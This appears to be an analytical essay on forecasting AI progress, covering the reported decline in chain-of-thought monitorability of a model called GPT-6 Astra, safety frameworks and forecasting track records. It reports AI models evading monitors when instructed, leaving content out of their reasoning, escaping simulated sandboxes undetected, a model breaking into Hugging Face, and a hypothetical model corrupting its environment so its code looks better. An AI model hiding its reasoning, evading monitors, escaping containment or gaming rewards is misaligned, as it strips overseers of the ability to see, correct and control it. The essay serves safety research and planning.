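Pachocki's figure does suggest that Astra is a long way from neuralese. GPT-4's depth is secret, but one of the deepest open models of 2025 has 94 layers with five sequential operations in each, or 470 operations, and doubling that gives 940. The researcher who collected the 13 arguments had set the threshold for neuralese at 10,000 operations without text. If GPT-4 was roughly as deep as that open model, Astra's total is less than a tenth of the threshold.

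Models with the same depth can still differ in ability, just as a chess grandmaster sees much more in ten seconds of thought than a beginner does. Pachocki could therefore be right about Astra's depth even if the model does far more than GPT-4 before it writes anything down.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol but does not attribute this to its architecture. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

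According to the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter answers therefore don't fully explain the drop.

OpenAI released the model partly because its tests showed better behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. The drop could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. If a model misbehaves in 10 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of cases, it raises 9 flags on average. It would raise 4.5 if the model misbehaved half as often, or if the model behaved the same and the monitor caught only 45%. A fall in flags is therefore weaker evidence of better behaviour when a model is harder to monitor. OpenAI has other evidence that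 Astra respects boundaries better, so some of the improvement is probably real.

### How much can models do without writing?

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated Redwood's tests on Astra a few days after the model's release. Astra had to answer immediately, without writing out any working.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 64% | 89% |
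| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and the collection has few long tasks. A direct fit to the short-answer tests gives about two and a half hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, on which Astra would presumably score zero, lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that no longer separate good models from very good ones gives about 9 minutes. The post's final estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

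One reader objected to adding imaginary benchmarks. The reply was that the curve is uninformative without some failures on long tasks, and that it would be surprising if Astra could do 32 hours of human work without writing out its reasoning. That seems reasonable, but the exact answer depends on how many imaginary benchmarks the researcher adds.

Even the bottom of the range is above the 7 minutes that Redwood had forecast for 2028. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes in the original study, and at one doubling a year it would have reached only about 4 minutes by September. The interval around that 3-minute estimate ran from less than one minute to more than an hour, so nobody knows how big the jump was. The individual scores are better evidence that a jump occurred.

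The UK AI Security Institute's December results show a similar jump in mathematics. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that Astra, without writing out steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the Institute had tested before Astra could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The Institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

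Another of its experiments tested a monitor that sees only actions. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The monitor never saw the model's reasoning, so a change in models' written reasoning can't be the direct cause of the decline in detection. Greater skill is a more likely explanation, and a capability forecast could have predicted that.

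*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated. By that measure, the May forecast got the direction right but underestimated the speed.

Astra still has to write out its reasoning during most serious work. Its ordinary time horizon is about a working week, roughly 100 times its estimated horizon without doing so. One reader of the Astra results argued that a person can consider whether to escape and what to do next in just a few minutes of private thought, and that a model on a long job gets many such opportunities. Another thought that a competent developer could still monitor a model capable of an hour's private thought, but was extremely worried about the trend.

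### Better prediction or a new architecture?

Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 warning and then a researcher at OpenAI, likewise attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) leaves open whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

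OpenAI published relevant evidence in November. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two properties that make monitoring harder, the ability to solve problems without written reasoning and the ability to control what the reasoning contains. They found that the first improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity is another way to express the prediction error that pretraining minimizes:

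perplexity = exp(−average log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Any company that gets better at pretraining will therefore probably also get a model that needs to write less.

They also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Looping may therefore have contributed, and the dispute is then about how much.

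draganover collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and argued that architecture can add to it. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary of that post by an AI model, gives some of the figures. On one benchmark, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models. OpenAI had included Astra when it fitted its own trend line, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look less unusual.

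If those second-hand figures are right, better prediction explains the long-run trend but only part of Astra's jump. Looping may explain the rest, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data or the later stages of training at the same time, and an outsider can't separate these effects. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI could compare two modest-sized models with the same data and the same perplexity, one with looped layers and one without.

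The second property, a model's control over its written reasoning, has a different history. In OpenAI's March study, a small Olmo model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten as RL went on. In November, Wang and colleagues reported that RL can also increase control, and so can training on text that other models wrote. A planner could not have worked out from a route forecast of only "more RL" whether control would rise or fall.

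### Training models to keep their reasoning informative

Developers may be able to recover some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's final output. They measure this by mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the chain of thought C, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A chain of thought that rules out two of them provides 1 bit, and one that settles the answer provides 2.

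The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's assessment of the text. This is a sensible precaution because Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning made a model's hacks less noticeable. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and it became easier to monitor in all three. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that didn't have this problem.

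The measure has an obvious gap because reasoning can predict what a model will do without revealing why. For example, a chain of thought that ends with "so I'll delete the file" strongly predicts the action even if it omits the motive. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model that can do half an hour of work without reasoning in text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies a related possibility, that RL with checkable rewards sometimes makes reasoning more monitorable without any special effort, which would be a good side effect of ordinary training.

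### Would a capability forecast have been enough?

The usual capability forecasts gave no warning of this. A planner who knew in 2025 what Astra would score on every popular benchmark, and when, would still not have known how much of its work people could read. The forecasts of neuralese drew attention to the right protection, which was readable reasoning, and anyone who took them seriously would have started to measure monitorability and look for other protections to replace it.

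The forecasts were less helpful about how the protection would weaken. Most of the markets were about when models would switch from text to something else, but the decline began while models were still writing in English. A planner who watched only for neuralese could have believed in September 2026 that nothing had happened yet. *AI 2027* has not failed on timing, since March 2027 is three months away, and the commercial reason it gave resembles the reported reason for Astra's design. But the mechanism it described was not recurrent depth, so it would be too generous to count the forecast as a success.

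A capability forecast based on perplexity might have done better, since perplexity measures general progress without specifying an architecture or a method of RL. Someone who knew how fast it was falling, and how closely unwritten reasoning followed it, could have predicted much of the decline without guessing that OpenAI would loop any layers. This supports the view that capability forecasts suffice, provided that forecasters choose a measure connected to the safety property they care about.

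Outsiders couldn't have made that forecast because OpenAI kept its perplexity figures private until November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released some of them and proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. But perplexity leaves out a good deal of progress in capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that open models with the same perplexity still gain general capability 52% as fast as the best open models do (95% interval: 35% to 75%), mainly because of improvements after pretraining. Perplexity also wouldn't show how well a model controls its written reasoning, which depends partly on RL and on where the training text came from.

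The next forecasts are specific enough to grade. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicted in September that within a year, developers would very probably no longer be able to rely on reading chains of thought as they do now. Barlark says the perplexity trend implies that models will complete hour-long tasks without visible reasoning by 2027. draganover has asked every leading company to publish its models' perplexities alongside their time horizons without written reasoning, and only OpenAI has done so.

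## Are routes harder to forecast than capability levels?

Someone who thinks capability forecasts are enough can generalize from the example of perplexity. A capability trend combines the work of thousands of researchers trying many methods at once. When one method stops producing gains, others take over, so the total can grow steadily even if nobody could have predicted which method would succeed next. Similarly, an investor can say more about a stock index than about any one company in it. Benchmarks also produce a series of dated scores that anyone can extrapolate and check, while methods produce no such series because each arrives only once, and often in secret.

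The argument assumes that capability forecasts are accurate and that a trend will continue regardless of which methods produce it. Both assumptions can be checked against the historical record.

### One year ahead

Epoch AI compares the median answers of the 421 people in the AI 2025 survey with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
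| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and the worst was 20 points off. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7.1 points too high, which is a large error relative to the actual gain. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 71.7%, and respondents expected a further gain of 16.3 points, but the actual gain was 9.2. Some respondents had argued that reasoning models would do especially well on this kind of problem, so a sensible argument about the route may have made the forecast worse.

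Revenue was the biggest miss. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, the growth rate they expected would have given only about $22 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose. The average squared error of these forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but these were the ones closest to what a safety planner needs to know, and the same respondents had forecast benchmarks very well.

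### Thirty years ahead

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast much further ahead. Cotra's biological-anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using reference points such as the computation in a human brain, and asked when developers would have that much. In simplified form,

years = log(needed / available) / log g

where needed and available are amounts of computation and g is the factor by which effective computing power grows each year. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as if they were extra chips.

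Cotra's median date was 2053, which now looks far too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But Cotra expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Effective computing power therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

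Those growth rates have a large effect on the date. The gap to close was roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The full models are also sensitive to growth rates. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox later put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

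Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate (on a logarithmic scale). This share is approximate because the retrospective also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in raw computing power, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a lower figure because a narrow task with a clear benchmark seemed unusually easy to optimize. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on the estimate of algorithmic progress.

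A forecast that names no methods counts all future changes of method as "algorithmic progress." Cotra's model needed an estimate of how much those changes would add up to, and that estimate was its least accurate. Its broad assumption about the route, that progress would come from scaling up deep learning, has held up much better than its predicted date. So over the long run, this route was easier to forecast than the timing, at least at that level of detail.

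Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reached a better conclusion about timing without choosing a route. He argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly, or it would be slow and researchers would find another method before the 2050s. This is perhaps the best example of a forecast that benefits from being vague about method. But it gives only a latest plausible date, and Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm change to upset Cotra's calculations. The retrospective doesn't count reasoning models as such a change. One critic replied that they were exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let developers improve models without training much larger ones.

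Researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress, the number that Cotra missed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3- to 4-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Over five years, 3-fold annual progress multiplies efficiency by 243, and 16-fold by about a million. The second estimate is higher partly because it includes improvements after pretraining and measures how efficiently a developer can match a level that others have already reached. So forecasters have to decide which methods count before they can settle even this one number.

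### Did reasoning models change the slope?

Capability trends appear to have changed when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, which suggests that they depend on the technical route. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The time horizon was on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means steady doubling. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

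Knowing one fact about how developers had built a model improved the forecast of what later models could do. But a forecaster could draw the second line only after several reasoning models existed, and on any single measure some smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. RL, reasoning length and computation per answer all increased over the same months, so the test can't separate their effects.

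The fourth measure, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL has not concentrated on those conditions. The lack of acceleration fits the view that the speed-up came from a particular kind of training, although WeirdML has only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

The date of the change is uncertain too. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that its composite index rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, while METR's trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI didn't announce o1 until September 2024, so either the April date is imprecise or something other than o1 began the acceleration.

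Part of the acceleration METR measured also comes from its choice of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, found growth since 2023 only about 20% faster than the long-run rate. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for old models make the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

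Even so, over two years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 13-fold, while one that doubles every 89 days grows nearly 300-fold. Anyone who extrapolated the long-run trend from the beginning of 2024 was therefore likely to forecast much too low.

Knowing the route doesn't guarantee a better forecast, however. Early in 2026, one forecaster attributed the fast trend to RL and expected a slowdown to begin that year, because RL would soon take up too much of the computing budget to keep growing so quickly. METR's November estimate was still a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Extending the recent trend would have given a better forecast than this reasonable argument about its cause.

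A further change may now be under way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Given that baseline, the doubling comes on top of the speed-up from reasoning models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who are professional AI forecasters, called that much AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to RL having made progress easier, without requiring extra research effort.

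Capability trends seem fairly independent of the technical route, except during major changes of method. A forecaster who ignores methods will usually notice such a change only after it has altered the scores.

### Objections to naming a method

Every detail that forecasters add makes the whole forecast less likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model reaches a 200-hour time horizon by August 2027, and a 50% chance that the first to do so will loop its layers. The combined claim has only a 30% chance, but the 60% estimate still holds for anyone who needs only the date. The lower probability is a fair objection to a long story that readers accept or reject as a whole. It is a weaker objection to a coarse claim such as "developers will use RL with automatic graders", which can be true despite many mistakes of the sort Kokotajlo made about Diplomacy.

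People tend to remember the forecasts that succeeded, which biases the record for both routes and capability levels. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about that year and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. Only two of the 12 concern methods. In October 2024, Jack Gallagher predicted that within a year developers would mostly have stopped using Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. This was graded partly correct because a rival called Muon became popular and was used to train models such as Kimi K2. The other, that models that keep learning as they read would match GPT-4 within six months, was wrong. Of the remaining ten predictions, mostly about capabilities and their effects, one was correct. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that predictions fail because they name a method.

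The remedy is to record forecasts before the outcome is known, and the same collection includes some good examples for 2035. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, expects no new trends by then beyond language models with transformers, scaled-up pretraining, reasoning and more kinds of input. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expects large language models to remain at the leading edge of AI for no more than a decade, so the two forecasts are unlikely both to be right.

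Secrecy is a more serious problem, because outsiders who can't see today's methods are at a disadvantage in predicting next year's. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies keep capabilities secret as well, and METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a full record of the best models. But a method may stay hidden for years after customers get the product and can see what it does. Forecasters can partly get around this by predicting a method's observable effects, such as reasoning that people can't read, which outsiders can test for without knowing the method itself.

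Anthropic's reason for the redactions also suggests that route forecasts could do harm. If a respected forecaster names a neglected method as the likely route, a company might try it sooner. The danger depends on how much the forecast adds to what developers already know. Researchers had discussed recurrent networks for decades, so a market on neuralese revealed little. Someone who has found a specific trick that works should be much more careful. They could give the forecast privately to a government institute, or publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which would let them prove later when they made it. Forecasts of capability and revenue can also do harm, since they attract investment.

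The last difficulty is deciding which forecasts were right, and it affects capability questions more than their supporters tend to admit. The AI 2025 survey had to void its question about persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework. METR's January task set does not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have settled a forecast of 200 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

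A measured horizon can also differ greatly from experience on the job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes much of the gap to the internal tasks being messier. So two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AI can do a week's work.

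### Do expert panels ask about methods?

None of the AI 2025 survey's 11 questions was about methods. *2025 in AI predictions* includes two forecasts for 2030 from LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel expects AI's share of US electricity use to rise from 1% to 7%, and the share of work hours that people do with AI's help to rise from 2% to 18%. Both forecasts concern AI's effects and would be equally compatible with System I or System R, though two examples can't show that LEAP never asks about methods.

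Müller and Bostrom asked experts about methods, but the experts only had to tick boxes, not give probabilities. Prediction markets do produce probabilities for questions about methods, such as the neuralese questions. The oldest market question that offers a lesson in how to word them will resolve soon.

### The transformer wager

AI researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. They had made the bet by October 2022, when the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022) listed it in the notes to an interview with Rush. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the same proposition, has stood at 64%. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters gave a 2024 version of the question 98%.

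The bet names an architecture and a date, which is more than most route forecasts do, but it doesn't define "Transformer-like". One trader asked whether mixtures of experts count, which are models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Another trader reported that Rush said they count as long as the experts are themselves transformers. Traders on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* raised the same problem with Mamba, which largely replaces attention with a running summary of the text. That market's creator promised to use personal judgment, and to resolve in favour of transformers if the result was too close to call.

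GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, so forecasters now need to know whether looped models count as transformers. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* offers a usable test, which a model passes if attention moves most of the information between tokens. Looping repeats the layers but adds no other way for tokens to influence one another, so a looped transformer passes regardless of the number of loops. Rush's reported answer about mixtures of experts supports the same conclusion, because the repeated part is still a transformer. Neuralese might fail the test, since the numbers carried from one step to the next also move information between tokens. It would depend on whether they moved more information than attention did, which would be hard to measure even with full access to the model.

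So a looped transformer should count, and the bet will very probably resolve in favour of transformers. The winning forecast will be correct but nearly useless for safety, because the bet's answer stayed the same between 2022 and 2026 while developers introduced large-scale outcome-based RL, long chains of thought and, reportedly, loops. One Manifold trader anticipated this and abandoned a position against transformers, expecting researchers to stop searching for new architectures and work on better RL instead.

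Clear wording would not have fixed that. The question has to be about a difference that matters to oversight, such as how much computation a model does before it writes anything. Even then, loose wording can make it hard to resolve. Another Manifold market, on whether transformers will prove to be the last breakthrough AGI needed, relies partly on statements from leading researchers, who are likely to disagree.

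### Writing a question that somebody can grade

Forecasters can separate the route from the date by asking a conditional question. For example, they can ask which design the first model with a 200-hour horizon will use, rather than whether neuralese will arrive by 2028. A planner who already has a capability forecast can then combine it with the route forecast, which isn't made wrong by a delay in capability.

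Forecasters should also spread their probability over several routes. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to ordinary transformers, 35% to looped ones, 5% to neuralese and 40% to the developer never disclosing the design. A standard penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to what happened. If the model is looped, the forecaster's penalty is about 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for someone who gave each option 25%. If it uses neuralese, the penalty is about 4.3 bits. Forecasters can therefore score well by leaning toward the right route without picking a single winner, and they are penalized for overconfidence.

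Leading indicators let forecasters update before the answer is known. Say a forecaster gives looped models a 30% chance, and then a major open developer releases one. If such a release is three times as likely in a world where leading companies are about to adopt loops, the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or 56%. The hard part is judging that factor of three, and indicators differ a lot in how much they reveal:

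- Purchases of training environments come before the training itself, and show which tasks developers care about. Anthropic's reported discussion of spending over $1 billion in a year was a strong hint of heavy RL. The sums don't show how easily a model could fool the graders.
- Open models reveal their architecture, but may reveal little else. Epoch AI explained three of DeepSeek's architectural techniques just three days before the company released R1. All three concerned the design of the network and none of them pointed to the RL that made R1 famous.
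- Published scaling results can show that a method improves with more computing power. But researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A method that disappoints in a small academic experiment could still win at a leading company.

Putting these pieces together gives a question like this one:

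> This question is about the first publicly available model for which METR publishes a 50% time horizon of at least 200 hours. Before it writes each token, does the model (a) run every layer once, (b) run some layers more than once, or (c) receive internal numbers from the end of the previous step as input to its early layers? If nobody discloses this, the answer is (d).

It would need the following rules:

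1. METR's first published central estimate counts, even if METR later revises it.
2. Evidence must come from the developer's documentation, a named employee's public statement or an inspection of published weights. It must identify both the model and the feature.
3. A model that fits both (b) and (c) counts as (c). The ordinary attention memory of earlier tokens doesn't count as (c).
4. If no qualifying evidence appears within 180 days of METR's estimate, the answer is (d).
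5. If METR publishes no such estimate by 30 June 2028, the question is void.

Astra is a useful test case, although its horizon is shorter. The anonymous report that it uses recurrent depth is very likely true, but it would not count toward resolution. The chief scientist's remark about Astra's depth would not count either, because it doesn't mention loops. Astra would therefore probably resolve as (d) unless OpenAI publishes the architectural details it has promised. This is a reason for forecasters to give (d) a substantial probability. If that probability is high, planners should expect to have to test a model's monitorability without knowing its design.

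## When would knowing the route change a safety plan?

A route forecast is worth having only if one of the possible answers would lead a planner to act differently. Otherwise it makes no difference to safety, even if it is accurate, precise and easy to grade.

### A worked decision

Suppose a government institute wants to be ready for the first model with a 200-hour time horizon and can afford one of two plans. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer will rely mostly on imitation, as with System I, and a 40% chance that the developer will rely mostly on outcome-based RL, as with System R. Call these route I and route R. Under the reading plan, the institute trains staff and builds software to read the model's chain of thought. Under the containment plan, it assumes that the reasoning may mislead people and restricts what the model can reach. These invented figures give the chance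 of a disaster under each plan:

| Plan | Route I | Route R | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2% | 12% | 6.0% |
| Containment | 5% | 6% | 5.4% |
| Whichever is better on the actual route | 2% | 6% | 3.6% |

Without a forecast, the institute should choose containment. Knowing the route for certain would cut the average risk from 5.4% to 3.6%, a reduction of 1.8 percentage points, or one third.

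Real forecasters make mistakes. If a forecaster names the correct route with probability q, whichever route it is, an institute that follows the forecast faces an average risk, in per cent, of

0.6 × [2q + 5(1 − q)] + 0.4 × [6q + 12(1 − q)] = 7.8 − 4.2q

This is below 5.4 only if q is more than about 57%. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would lower the risk to about 4.9%, less than a third of the reduction that perfect knowledge would give.

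How accurate a forecast must be to change the plan depends on what the institute already believes. Reading is the better plan only if route I has a probability above two-thirds. If the institute starts at 60%, a fairly modest forecast can raise the probability past that threshold. But now that the leading companies spend heavily on outcome-based RL, the institute might reasonably give route R 90%. A forecaster who predicted route I would then have to be right about 95% of the time to change the plan, and even perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.3 points. Forecasting the choice between imitation and RL was therefore much more valuable in 2021 than it is now.

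A compromise also makes forecasts less valuable. If the institute could combine the two plans, with a 3% risk on route I and 7% on route R, its average risk without a forecast would be 4.6%, and knowing the route for certain would lower that by 1 percentage point. If one plan is better than the others on both routes, the institute should choose it, and even a perfect forecast is worth nothing. People who think capability forecasts are enough can be read as claiming that most good protections are better than the alternatives on both routes.

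The institute needs a forecast of the route only if preparing the protections takes longer than the warning it will get. If it will learn the route six months before it needs the protections, and either plan takes three months to carry out, it can wait until then to choose.

### Plans that assume a route

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a series of plans using what he called nearcasting, which means working out what people should do if transformative AI arrives very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. He used Cotra's imaginary company, Magma, and its training recipe, and assumed Magma would have between six months and two years to prepare before a rival was likely to deploy a similar system.

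Karnofsky could give specific advice because he assumed a particular route. Magma trains its model by reward, so much of the plan is about rewarding the right things. In one example, a model writes code that seems to work but also corrupts the development environment so that the code looks better than it is. If the supervisor misses this, training reinforces it. Magma can compensate with extra-large penalties for the tricks it catches. If it catches one in five, four tricks are rewarded for each one penalized, so the penalty has to be more than four times the reward for a successful trick. Magma can also search for unusual inputs that make the model misbehave, and train against those. A company on route I would have little use for the advice about rewards.

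Other parts of the plan would still apply if the route changed. Magma faces the same dilemma however it trains its model. It might cause a catastrophe by deploying a dangerous system, but if it holds back, a less careful company might deploy one first.

Nearcasting also shows that a capability forecast can contain some information about the route. If a 200-hour horizon is less than a year away, developers have little time to invent, test and scale up a completely new method, so they will probably use methods close to today's. A planner who expects the same capability in 2040 can't assume that.

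Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety explicitly assumes that developers will stay within the current paradigm, in which systems improve through learning and search with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Because the assumption is explicit, readers know what kind of news should make them reconsider the plan. But Systems I and R both fit the assumption, so it wouldn't help the institute choose between reading and containment.

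### What triggers a company's safety rules?

Companies' safety frameworks mostly don't mention a route. OpenAI says it created its Preparedness Framework to identify progress in capability and plan for new capabilities as they emerge. In September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. A model reaches that level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. As with biological weapons, the harm to victims doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model.

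Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, also matched capability levels to protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its main table still starts from capabilities and how people use them. One row covers AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Version 3.4 has been in force since July, according to Anthropic's policy page.

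Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. But one safeguard in its February 2025 version depended on how a model reasons. For models capable enough to start undermining human control, the framework proposed an automated monitor that reads their written reasoning, and it acknowledged that this would no longer be enough once a model could reason effectively in ways nobody could monitor.

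A threshold is only useful if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Deciding whether a new model is better than an old one is easier than deciding whether it could transform AI research.

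The route matters once a model crosses a threshold, because the company then has to show that its protections work. For models that could sabotage important work, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers produce evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes several such arguments. One is that the particular training processes Anthropic used are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. Another relies on the company's experience with its earlier models, and it weakens if the company changes its methods. A good record with models like System I would be much weaker evidence about a first System R, even if the two had the same score.

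OpenAI went further in August and tied a safety rule directly to a training method. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the break-in, the company required a new kind of monitoring for all RL on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. They increase computation by about 20%.

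It makes sense for this trigger to combine capability and method, because a model only predicts existing text during pretraining but may take millions of actions during RL, some of which could let it break out of the training environment. If RL used 40% of a company's training computation, monitoring all of the RL would add 8% to the total.

The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without this monitoring because, according to Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A better route forecast might not have corrected that estimate, but a rule requiring the monitoring on every large RL run wouldn't have depended on it.

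OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on models it intended to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tried smaller ones. The company thus responded to evidence about a capability by restricting a training method.

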